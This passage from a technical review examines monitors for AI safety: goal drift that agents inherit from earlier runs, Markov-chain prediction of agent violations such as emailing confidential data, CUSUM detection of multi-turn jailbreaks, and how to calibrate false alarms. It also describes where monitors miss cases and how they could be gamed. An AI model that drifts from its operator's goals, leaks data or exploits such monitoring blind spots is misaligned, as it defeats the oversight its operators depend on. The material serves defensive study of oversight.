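Newer models resist this pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the trading simulation with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without reasoning. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted over 30 steps, while the older GPT-4o-mini did.

The researchers then had each newer model take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognized the right goal but had trouble getting back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a longer test that also involved a change of goal.

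This fits the idea that agents copy what they find in the transcript, but part of the effect comes from how Menon and colleagues measured drift. Their score counts everything the agent holds, so a model that takes over a bad portfolio starts with a high score and has to sell stocks to lower it. In the longer test, many models invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that existing holdings were part of the budget. All the takeovers in the simpler test began from the same GPT-4o-mini transcript, so another transcript might give different results.

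The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where most models recovered after taking over. That experiment also shows that goal drift isn't always harmful. The system prompt told agents to put insured patients first, and an agent counted as drifting if it put the sickest patients first instead.

An agent can inherit drift when an operator switches models partway through a task, or when it receives notes from earlier runs, including notes a self-modifying agent leaves for itself. The operator should compare the new agent's behavior with the original instructions rather than with its first few steps after the handover, which could already contain the drift.

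### A chain that predicts violations

Dhodapkar and Pishori built a monitor for harm that depends on the sequence of steps. After each step, it records three things about the run:

- the most sensitive data the agent has seen, on a five-level scale from none to credentials such as passwords
- the most powerful kind of tool it has used, on a four-level scale from reading files to network access
- how reversible its actions are, on a three-level scale

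The data and tool levels cannot go down during a run. Twelve fixed rules map the 60 possible combinations to five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. In the leak example, reading the confidential file moves the run to mild, and writing the summary to a file leaves it there. Emailing the summary moves it to violated, because the agent has now seen sensitive data and taken an irreversible action over the network.

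The researchers then treated the risk level as a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next level depends only on the present one. They estimated these chances from 285 runs by Claude Sonnet on simulated office and technical tasks:

| Level now | Safe next | Mild next | Elevated next | Critical next | Violated next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Mild | 0% | 74% | 13% | 0% | 13% |
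| Elevated | 0% | 0% | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 7% |
| Violated | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Let v_h(i) be the chance that a run now at level i reaches a violation within h steps, and P(i, j) the chance of moving from level i to level j in one step. Then

v_h(i) = Σ P(i, j) × v_(h−1)(j)

where the sum runs over all five levels j. The value of v is always 1 for the violated level, and v_0 is 0 for the others.

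A run at the mild level has a 13% chance of a violation on the next step. Within two steps it can violate immediately, stay mild and then violate, or move to elevated and then violate:

0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 = 0.235

Repeating the calculation gives 32% within three steps and 45% within five. The paper gives 46.3% for five steps, and the difference comes from rounding in the table. A run at the elevated or critical level has a 7% chance of a violation at every step, so the chance within five steps is 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%.

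Critical runs appear safer than mild ones in the table because it pools different kinds of task, and mild levels were especially common in tasks that usually ended in a violation. The researchers therefore estimated a separate chain for each kind of task. In research and communication tasks, the five-step risk was 85% from the mild level and 97% from the elevated level. At every level, the risk was between 56% and 67% in data-handling tasks and below 5% in system administration and debugging. The monitor raises an alarm when this risk exceeds a threshold.

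On 72 test runs, the monitor caught 36 of 38 violations (94.7%) and wrongly flagged 4 of 34 safe runs (11.8%). Its warnings came an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. Claude Haiku, judging one step at a time, caught 52.6% of violations and flagged 38.2% of safe runs. Showing Haiku the three latest actions raised these figures to 57.9% and 47.1%. With so few test runs, the monitor's 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 83% to 99% for detection and 5% to 27% for false alarms.

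### Task type explains most of the result

Violations were very unevenly distributed among the four kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Runs | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Debugging | 67 | 2 |

Flagging every communication and data-handling run, regardless of what the agent did, would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). The monitor's results on the test runs were almost the same.

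The monitor may be doing little more than flagging runs by task type. The paper recommends a threshold of about 0.4 to 0.5. In data-handling tasks, the five-step risk is above that from every level, so the monitor would flag every run. In the two technical kinds of task, the risk is always below 5%, so it would flag none. The test set was a fifth of all runs, which should include about four safe data-handling runs and one technical run with a violation. Flagging by task type alone would therefore produce about four false alarms and one miss. The monitor had four false alarms and two misses.

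A better test would measure whether the monitor can separate the 80 data-handling runs that ended in a violation from the 20 that didn't. Flagging every run of a certain type gives the operator plenty of warning but doesn't show which runs to stop.

Dhodapkar and Pishori also report that every agent will eventually violate safety if it runs unsupervised for long enough. This result follows from their model, which has no "task finished" state. A violation is the only state that a run can't leave, so even a tiny risk per step eventually adds up to certainty. If runs could also finish safely, the eventual risk could be much lower. For example, a run at the critical level with a 7% chance of violating at each step, a 13% chance of finishing safely and an 80% chance of continuing at that level would have an eventual risk of 7/(7 + 13), or 35%. They say that the risk within a task's expected length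 is what matters in practice.

The labels are a more serious problem. Fixed rules based on tool names and file sensitivity labeled 85% of the steps, and Claude Haiku labeled the rest. The monitor uses the same kind of classifier to track a run, so the test mostly measures how well the monitor predicts the output of its own rules. Those rules can't take an email's contents into account, so a run can count as a violation even if the agent removes every personal detail from a report before sending it. This may be why every communication run counted as a violation.

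This also makes the comparison with the judge unfair. The judge had to decide whether each action was a violation without knowing the rules used to label them. If it correctly passed an email with nothing sensitive in it, the test could count that as a miss.

Predicting harm from innocent-looking steps seems to be hard for language models in general. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested whether models could predict a bad ending from the early part of a run, before anything openly unethical had happened. The models struggled, and did worse with reasoning switched on. *PASTABench* (2026) adds the problem of timing, since stopping an agent too early disrupts normal work and stopping it too late may allow irreversible harm.

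### Adding up evidence across turns

In a multi-turn jailbreak, a user spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages until the model complies. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, adapted CUSUM to detect these attacks before they succeed. At each turn, a small network reads the activations of the model under attack, Qwen2.5-7B, and produces a risk score r between 0 and 1. The system converts the score to log-odds:

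Λ = log(r / (1 − r))

The system adds each turn's log-odds to a CUSUM, with the average log-odds in harmless conversations as the allowance. If harmless turns typically score 0.10, the allowance is −2.20. Suppose a user steers a conversation through turns that score 0.20, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40. Their log-odds exceed the allowance by 0.81, 1.35, 1.58 and 1.79, so the running sum is 0.81, 2.16, 3.74 and 5.53. With an alarm limit of 5, the system raises an alarm at the fourth turn, although a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would pass all four.

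When the sum is fairly high but still below the limit, the system simulates eight continuations in which the user attacks and eight in which the user is harmless, each three turns long. If the simulated sums differ enough between the two groups, the system raises the alarm early.

Yan and colleagues tested the system on three collections of attacks. It raised the alarm an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model complied, and raised false alarms in 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations. Five ordinary filters that checked each turn separately raised the alarm an average of 0.07 to 0.89 turns after the model complied. The best method that retrained the model itself gave 0.31 to 0.55 turns of warning, with slightly fewer false alarms.

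Accumulation with the CUSUM mainly reduced false alarms. On the largest collection, removing it lengthened the advance warning from 1.11 to 1.49 turns and raised the share of attacks caught from 88.7% to 93.8%. However, false alarms also rose, from 7.9% to 13.8%. Removing the simulated futures shortened the warning to 0.53 turns.

How early the warning comes also depends on what counts as compliance. The researchers counted the model as having complied at the first answer that at least two of three safety classifiers rated harmful. If one classifier is enough, the warning comes on average 1.53 turns after the first answer that any of them rated harmful.

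A false-alarm rate of 7.9% would also be hard to manage in ordinary use. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 conversations include 100 attacks. The system would catch about 89 of them and flag about 7,900 harmless conversations, so only about one alarm in 90 would be real.

The conversations in the largest collection averaged only about five turns, and the method might do worse on longer ones. Because the allowance is no higher than the average score in harmless conversations, the sum doesn't tend to fall back toward zero. In a harmless conversation with independent scores, the sum typically grows with the square root of the number of turns, so it would be about 4.5 times as high after 100 turns as after five. A slightly larger allowance would fix this but delay the alarm.

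All the tests used one 7-billion-parameter model. The harmless conversations covered the same topics as the attacks, but GPT-4o wrote them, so differences in writing style could have helped the system tell the two apart. But shuffling the turns lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.908 to 0.633, which suggests that the system relies on how a conversation develops.

### A collapse that the detectors missed

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) studied much longer conversations, of 100 turns each. The model had to keep track of something that kept changing, such as the stock in several warehouses. Every turn had an exact answer, so Şenol could measure accuracy throughout. Şenol ran 30 conversations each with GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B.

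All three models started at about 60% accuracy and fell to about 10% after turn 20, even in conversations where the questions never became harder. When the model received a correct summary of the current state instead of the full conversation, its accuracy over turns 21 to 100 averaged 65% to 71%.

An operator wouldn't normally know the right answers, so Şenol tested whether other measurements could warn of falling accuracy. In GPT-4o-mini's conversations, accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last 20. Over the same period, the similarity between repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and a measure of logical coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. Agreement between repeated answers fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but mostly after accuracy had collapsed. A model can reason coherently from a wrong stock count and repeat the same mistake each time.

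Şenol applied CUSUM, EWMA and three other detectors to these measurements, setting their limits to keep false alarms to at most 5% of stable conversations. None gave reliable warnings across models. One reason is that the supposedly stable conversations also collapsed. The decline began at the first turn, so the reference already included it.

To remove this problem, Şenol also tested the detectors on conversations that used the correct summaries, where the only changes were planned increases or decreases in difficulty. A CUSUM on accuracy, with rules developed on GPT-4o-mini, caught 6 of 18 changes for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma within 33 turns. A rule based on coherence caught 11 for Llama and 16 for Gemma, but it also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 stable conversations, respectively.

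### How much one conversation can reveal

Part of the difficulty is that 100 turns contain little data. Suppose a monitor averages accuracy over the last W turns of m conversations. Accuracy was p₀ before a change and is p₁ after it. A single check with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the drop with 80% probability only if

p₀ − p₁ ≥ (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / √(mW)

With a starting accuracy of 80% and a window of 20 turns, the smallest detectable drop is 24 percentage points for one conversation, 10 points for six conversations and 5 points for 18. Checking repeatedly requires a stricter limit. If the monitor checks after every turn from 34 to 100 and divides the 5% among those checks, the smallest detectable drops rise to 38, 15 and 9 points.

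The formula applies to averages over a fixed window, so it isn't a limit on every detector. A window of 50 turns would lower the 24 points to about 15 but lengthen the delay. The detectors Şenol simulated did worse than the formula suggests. With one conversation, they reached 80% detection within 33 turns only for drops of about 50 points. Combining six conversations at each turn lowered this to 20 points, and combining 18 lowered it to 10.

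The main collapse went unnoticed because the correct answers and a baseline of normal behavior were missing. Small samples can't explain it, since a fall from 60% to 10% is large enough to detect in one conversation. An operator could supply the answers by using test conversations where they are known, and the baseline by comparing late turns with the opening turns of many other conversations.

The study measured accuracy rather than harm, so a wrong stock count doesn't show that the model has become more willing to help with something dangerous. The models were also fairly weak. Şenol couldn't include a newer one, Gemma 4 31B, because even the hardest questions in the calibration test were too easy for it. Still, the results are a reason not to treat steady, coherent replies as evidence that a long conversation is going well.

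### A simple threshold can compete

False alarms build up over the checks within a run, just as they do over days. Gao (2026) notes in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that ten independent checks, each with a 5% false alarm rate, give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. An operator who wants to interrupt at most 5% of safe runs therefore has to set the threshold by measuring false alarms across whole runs.

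Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested a simple way to do this. Take a sample of safe runs and record the highest risk score in each. Then choose the lowest threshold for which

(number of safe runs that cross it + 1) / (number of safe runs + 1) ≤ target false-alarm rate

With 99 safe runs and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, at most four of those runs may cross the threshold. This keeps the rate at or below 5% on average, provided future runs resemble the sample.

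An unlucky sample could still produce a threshold that is too low. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, an operator needs at least 59 independent safe runs (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%), with the threshold set at the highest score among them. Repeated runs of the same task don't count as independent.

Schirmer and colleagues compared this approach with two versions of a sequential test called e-valuator. The test estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a bad run than in a good one, and raises an alarm when that ratio is high enough. The researchers gave all the monitors the same risk scores and tested them on step-by-step mathematics, single harmful replies, and conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave.

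The simple thresholds caught more of the harmful replies than any other monitor, while one version of the sequential test caught the most bad conversations. The thresholds also raised alarms earlier on all the tasks, about halfway through the solution in mathematics. This lead in timing may be partly an artifact, because the researchers averaged the delay only over the cases each monitor caught. A monitor that misses the difficult cases can look faster than one that catches them late.

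A single threshold can do this well partly because the classifier's input can include earlier turns. In the conversation test, Llama Guard scored the entire conversation up to each turn, so its latest score could already reflect a gradual escalation. Accumulating scores across turns would probably help more with a filter that scores only the newest message.

The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of rule. The monitors caught nearly all harmful cases when they used scores from a classifier trained to spot harm in unfinished replies. They caught fewer than 80% using Llama Guard on conversations, even when the researchers allowed more false alarms.

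Scores that rank runs well can still make poor alarms. Gao monitored an agent's activations for signs that it would obey malicious instructions planted in its data. One monitor had a ROC-AUC of 0.92 across individual attempts. But each task had ten attempts, and at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of tasks, the monitor caught none of the 38 tasks that included an unsafe attempt. The main monitors, with thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% of tasks, raised them on 19% to 20%. ROC-AUC measures how well scores separate safe from unsafe attempts overall, while a strict threshold depends on the few safe tasks with the highest scores.

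## What each method detects at the same false-alarm rate

Most of the monitors described so far have published false-alarm rates between 2% and 10%, but these rates can't be compared directly because they are shares of different things. Nghiem and colleagues report 2.0% of safe checkpoints, Kaplan allows 5% for each comparison of two models, and Leong reports 2.0% to 9.5% of 500-prompt streams. At a 5% false-alarm rate per run, a monitor that runs every hour would produce about 440 false alarms a year, while a test that runs on four new model versions a year would produce one every five years.

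A looser alarm limit catches more drift but also raises more false alarms. Leong replayed stored scores from the DeBERTa filter in streams where the harmful share of prompts rose to 15%. The KS monitor detected the change in 57% of streams at a limit with a 4% false-alarm rate, but in only 37% and 33% at two limits with a 2% rate.

### Converting one rate into another

*Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) lists three common ways to limit false alarms: a minimum average run length, a maximum probability of a false alarm by a set time, and a maximum probability over the whole stream. If false alarms come at a steady random rate, the first converts into the second:

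chance of a false alarm within n checks = 1 − e^(−n / average run length)

The CUSUM that detects only rising risk has an average run length of about 930 batches. Its chance of a false alarm is 5.4% a year with weekly batches and 32% with daily batches. With hourly batches, it raises about nine false alarms a year on average. An average run length cannot be converted into the third kind of limit, because such a chart is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

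The conversion is less reliable when errors cluster. Each training run in the study by Nghiem and colleagues had 13 checkpoints, so a false-alarm rate of 2.0% per checkpoint would mean 23% per run if errors were independent. None of the 12 runs that stayed safe set off the monitor, but with so few runs, the true rate per run could still be as high as 22%.

Repeating an ordinary test has the opposite problem, because its false-alarm rate per stream is much higher than its rate per test. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) monitored an AI judge by having it rescore answers that people had already labeled. One monitor ran a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on a rolling window after every new score. It raised false alarms in 75% of unchanged streams on one dataset and 67% on another. When the judge did change, the test seemed to detect 73% of the changes on the first dataset. But it raised an alarm in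 every stream, and in the other 27% the alarm came before the change.

A fixed cutoff can also produce very different false-alarm rates at different batch sizes. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) monitored census data for 30 simulated days with the population stability index, a common measure of the difference between two histograms. The data had not changed, but the index raised alarms on all 30 days when each batch had 50 records and the cutoff was the customary 0.2. At the same cutoff, it raised alarms on about 12 days with 150 records per batch and on fewer than two days with 200.

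### Many metrics and rare drift

Operators usually watch several metrics at once. If 20 independent metrics each have a 1% chance of a false alarm per week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a week is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, which works out to about ten false alarms a year. The combined rate is different if the metrics are correlated, but Leong notes that it always lies between the largest individual rate and the sum of the rates, here between 1% and 20%.

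The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false-alarm rate among the metrics. To keep the weekly total at 1%, each of the 20 metrics is allowed 0.05%. In a two-sided test, this raises the smallest detectable drift in each metric by about 26%. Avoiding that increase requires 60% more outputs. Singh concludes that the correction substantially reduces false alarms, but the detailed results list the same number of false alarms with and without it.

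Adding monitors can make detection look better than it is. Leong took 49 harmful prompts that an attack program had altered until DeBERTa passed them, and raised an alarm whenever another filter's score disagreed strongly with DeBERTa's. The best single filter paired with DeBERTa caught 46 of the 49. Adding a second raised the total to 48, and a third caught no more. The thresholds stayed the same as filters were added, so each new filter could also bring more false alarms.

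When drift is rare, most alarms from even a single accurate test are false. Suppose 1 window in 100 contains drift, and a test detects 95% of drift with a 5% false-positive rate. In 10,000 windows, it raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 16% of its alarms are correct. Detecting all the drift at the same false-positive rate would raise that figure only to 17%. Tightening the alarm limit helps much more. If the test statistic follows a bell curve, a limit that cuts the false-positive rate to 1% still detects 83% of the drift, and 46% of the alarms are correct.

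Repeating the original test on fresh outputs works better still. Both tests would raise an alarm in about 90 of the 100 windows with drift and 25 of the 9,900 without it, so 78% of the windows flagged twice would contain drift. But repetition removes only false alarms due to chance. If a new group of customers set off the first alarm, they will probably set off the second too.

### Methods compared on equal terms

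The earlier bell-curve example allows a fair comparison between testing each week separately and using the CUSUM. An operator averages 100 risk scores a week, and the weekly averages have a standard deviation of 0.008. Both methods have an average run length of 930 weeks, and the reference average is known exactly.

| Lasting rise in the average score | Average delay, separate weekly tests | Average delay, CUSUM |
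|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 52 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 0.016 | 7 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 0.024 | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |

The CUSUM detects the smallest rise five times as fast, but a simple quarterly test of all 1,300 outputs provides much of the same benefit. At the same yearly false-alarm rate, the quarterly test would have about a 92% chance of detecting a rise of 0.008 after one full quarter of drift. An operator who doesn't want to maintain a chart can do fairly well with larger, less frequent comparisons against a frozen reference.

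Few published studies compare detectors at the same false-alarm rate. *What Changed?* (2026) did so for several standard drift detectors on simple artificial data streams, tuning each to raise no false alarms on unchanged streams. Two detectors still raised false alarms at every setting tried. Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM, needed a limit so high that it missed every change of one type. Even this matching is rough, because with only ten streams of each type, zero observed false alarms is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%.

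Li compared Page–Hinkley with a betting test after a real change, in which a newer model replaced the judge and scored most qualities slightly higher. Both methods raised false alarms in fewer than 10% of unchanged streams. Page–Hinkley detected the change in 8% of streams on one dataset and 40% on the other, while the betting test detected it in 97% and 83%. Leong found no such advantage for betting over KS when both had the same reference scores. The best method seems to depend on the data and the kind of change.

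Methods may also differ in what counts as a false alarm. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) compared several monitors, each at its own stated error target, and warns that the results are not a ranking. One of its monitors responds to any change in the scores, while others respond only to a change in the error rate. If the scores change but the error rate doesn't, an alarm is correct for the first and false for the others. The same problem affects any comparison between KS and a test that detects only harmful change.

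Detection delays, like detection rates, need careful comparison. Zhou and colleagues compared monitors at equal average run lengths. When a monitor raised no alarm, they counted the delay as lasting until the end of the stream, so missing the hard cases couldn't make a monitor look fast.

### A small, steady share of harmful prompts

In Leong's simulation of a steady trickle of harmful prompts, CUSUM and EWMA reached 80% detection when 4% of prompts were harmful, while the KS monitor reached it only at 20%.

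| Monitor | Smallest share detected | Delay at that share | Delay at a 12% share | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS, 100-score window | 20% | 365 prompts | 1,421 prompts | 8% |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5 | 4% | 931 prompts | 88 prompts | 6% |
| EWMA, λ = 0.05 | 4% | 917 prompts | 97 prompts | 4% |

At a 12% share, CUSUM detected every change and KS detected only 55%. KS does poorly because it uses only the latest 100 scores. CUSUM and EWMA may detect shares below 4%, which Leong didn't test.

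The long delay at 4% is less serious than the number of prompts alone would imply, because few of them were harmful. About 37 harmful prompts (4% of 931) had arrived when CUSUM raised its alarm, compared with about 73 before the KS alarm at a 20% share. An operator who cares about total harm should count the harmful prompts that arrive before the alarm as well as the total number of prompts.

The false-alarm rates were not equal, but this doesn't explain the gap between KS and the charts. KS had the most false alarms, so tightening its limit to match the others would have made its detection worse. The difference between 6% and 4% is probably chance. If Leong measured these rates on 50 streams, the number used to set the limits, they amount to three and two false alarms.

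Two other limits matter more. The harmful scores were drawn from a bell curve cut off at 0 and 1, whose mean and spread came from DeBERTa's scores for paraphrased harmful prompts. Real scores bunch at the ends, and a harmful prompt that scores near zero adds nothing to a CUSUM. Every monitor also started when the harmful prompts did. In real use, a monitor might run for months before any drift, with many chances to raise a false alarm.

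### False alarms on mixed traffic

A harmless mixture of traffic raised the false-alarm rate of Leong's KS monitor from 4.3% to 23.4%, and recalibration brought it down to 2.6%. The rise could be larger in practice. Before the test, Leong removed the supposedly harmless prompts that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, including most of the fiction, but a real service would still receive such prompts. Code also made up only about 2% of the mixture instead of the intended 15%.

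CUSUM's false-alarm rate rose to 100% in one run, but only from 6.1% to 6.6% in another run of nominally the same experiment. Leong doesn't reconcile the two results or make any claim about how CUSUM handles mixed traffic. Although CUSUM did best when the harmful share was small, it might therefore be unusable on real traffic without careful calibration.

CUSUM's allowance could explain why the results differ so much. For DeBERTa's harmless scores, an allowance of half a standard deviation is about 0.04. A mixture that raises the average score by more than that would set off an alarm in every long stream, while a much smaller rise would have little effect. A modest difference in how the two runs prepared their data could have produced opposite results, but nobody has checked whether it did.

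### The four methods side by side

The table below uses one well-documented test of each method: Kaplan's question batteries, Nghiem and colleagues' seven-trait monitor, and the KS and CUSUM monitors from Leong's simulation. The drift sizes are in different units, so they can't be ranked across columns.

| | Graded scores | Internal readings | Distribution tests | Trend charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
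| Access needed | Queries to both versions, and a fixed judge | Model weights, and some deliberately misaligned copies | A filter's scores or embeddings | Scores in time order, and a stable reference |
| False alarms | 5% per comparison | 2.0% of safe checkpoints | 8% of streams | 6% of streams |
| Smallest drift seen | 3 to 11 points in the share of aligned answers | Misaligned answers above 6%, its target level | 20% harmful share | 4% harmful share |
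| Delay | Until the next scheduled test | Usually none after misalignment passes 6% | 365 prompts | 931 prompts |
| Harmless triggers | A new judge or server; ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on correct data; longer training | New topics or writing styles | Lasting changes in traffic; correlated outputs |
| Characteristic misses | Drift that reasoning hides; behavior that no question covers | A model that was misaligned from the start | Small harmful shares; harmful text with low scores | Drift that a moving reference absorbs; harmful text with low scores |

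A matched control can show whether ordinary fine-tuning caused an alarm. All of these figures become less reliable if an attacker optimizes the system against the monitor or if training rewards low risk scores.

### Cheap alarms that trigger costly tests

It makes sense to run a method that needs few resources all the time and a more demanding one only after an alarm. Nghiem and colleagues recommend using their monitor this way, with each alarm triggering a full behavioral test. Suppose 100 of 10,000 checkpoints are dangerous and the monitor performs as well as in the main test. It would flag about 295 checkpoints, of which 98 would be dangerous. The operator would run 295 behavioral tests instead of 10,000 and miss about two dangerous checkpoints. The monitor can be allowed a higher false-alarm rate because each false alarm only adds one behavioral test.

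Li tested a staged system for catching declines in the quality of a model's answers. A cheap judge scores every answer and a stronger judge, which costs eight times as much, scores only a sample. Compared with using the strong judge on everything, the cost is

relative cost = 0.125 + share of answers the strong judge scores

The sample can be a fixed share, or it can grow as evidence of a decline builds up. In the growing version, a betting test combines both judges' scores, and the chance of sending the next answer to the strong judge is

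floor + (1 − floor) × (current wealth / wealth needed for an alarm)

With a floor of 5% and wealth at 40% of the alarm level, the strong judge would score 43% of answers. The growing sample cost 21% to 28% as much as full evaluation, while a fixed 30% sample cost 43% as much and detected 72% of the declines. The growing sample was slower to raise an alarm, and on the faintest declines it did no better than a fixed sample of similar cost.

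Staging fails if the first stage can't detect the problem. Li tested declines that the cheap judge couldn't recognize, using only that judge's scores to choose which answers to send to the strong judge. One selection rule never responded, and another sent so many answers to the strong judge that it cost nearly 90% as much as full evaluation. It is therefore worth having the expensive method check some randomly chosen answers even when the cheap one raises no alarm. When a mild decline affected only one topic, a single test of all the answers together missed it at every sampling rate Li tried, while separate tests for each topic could detect it.

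Before acting on an alarm, the operator should check whether the judge has changed. Li's system checks continuously by having the judge rescore one of 200 human-labeled answers after every five new ones. The labeled answers never change, so a lasting shift in their scores has to come from the judge. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions partway through an experiment, the system wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 runs if it waited for 50 more answers before deciding, and in 10 if it waited for 300. These checks need to be frequent. When the system had only 50 labeled answers and the judge rescored one after every 20 new ones, it attributed 48 of 60 simulated changes in the judge to the product.

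### Where to set the limit

The right alarm limit depends on what a missed drift and a false alarm would cost. The expected cost per window is

(share of windows with drift × chance of a miss × cost of a miss) + (share without drift × false-positive rate × cost of a false alarm)

Let M be the loss from a miss and F the loss from a false alarm, with drift in 1% of windows as before. The expected loss per window is 0.0005M + 0.0495F for the looser limit (95% detection, 5% false positives) and 0.00168M + 0.0099F for the stricter one (83% detection, 1% false positives). The looser limit is better only if M is more than about 34 times F. That could easily be true when an alarm only triggers an automatic retest, but it is less likely when an alarm takes a product offline. Frequent false alarms may also lead engineers to ignore the monitor or switch it off, as Singh warns.

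A miss does less harm when another check follows soon. If weekly checks each detect 83% of drift independently, 97% of lasting drift sets off an alarm within two weeks. A miss then usually means one more week of harm, which favors the stricter limit. A test before a release may be the last check for months, so the operator may want a 95% chance of detection instead of the usual 80%. By Kaplan's figures, that increase raises the minimum detectable drift by 29% unless the test uses about two thirds more questions.
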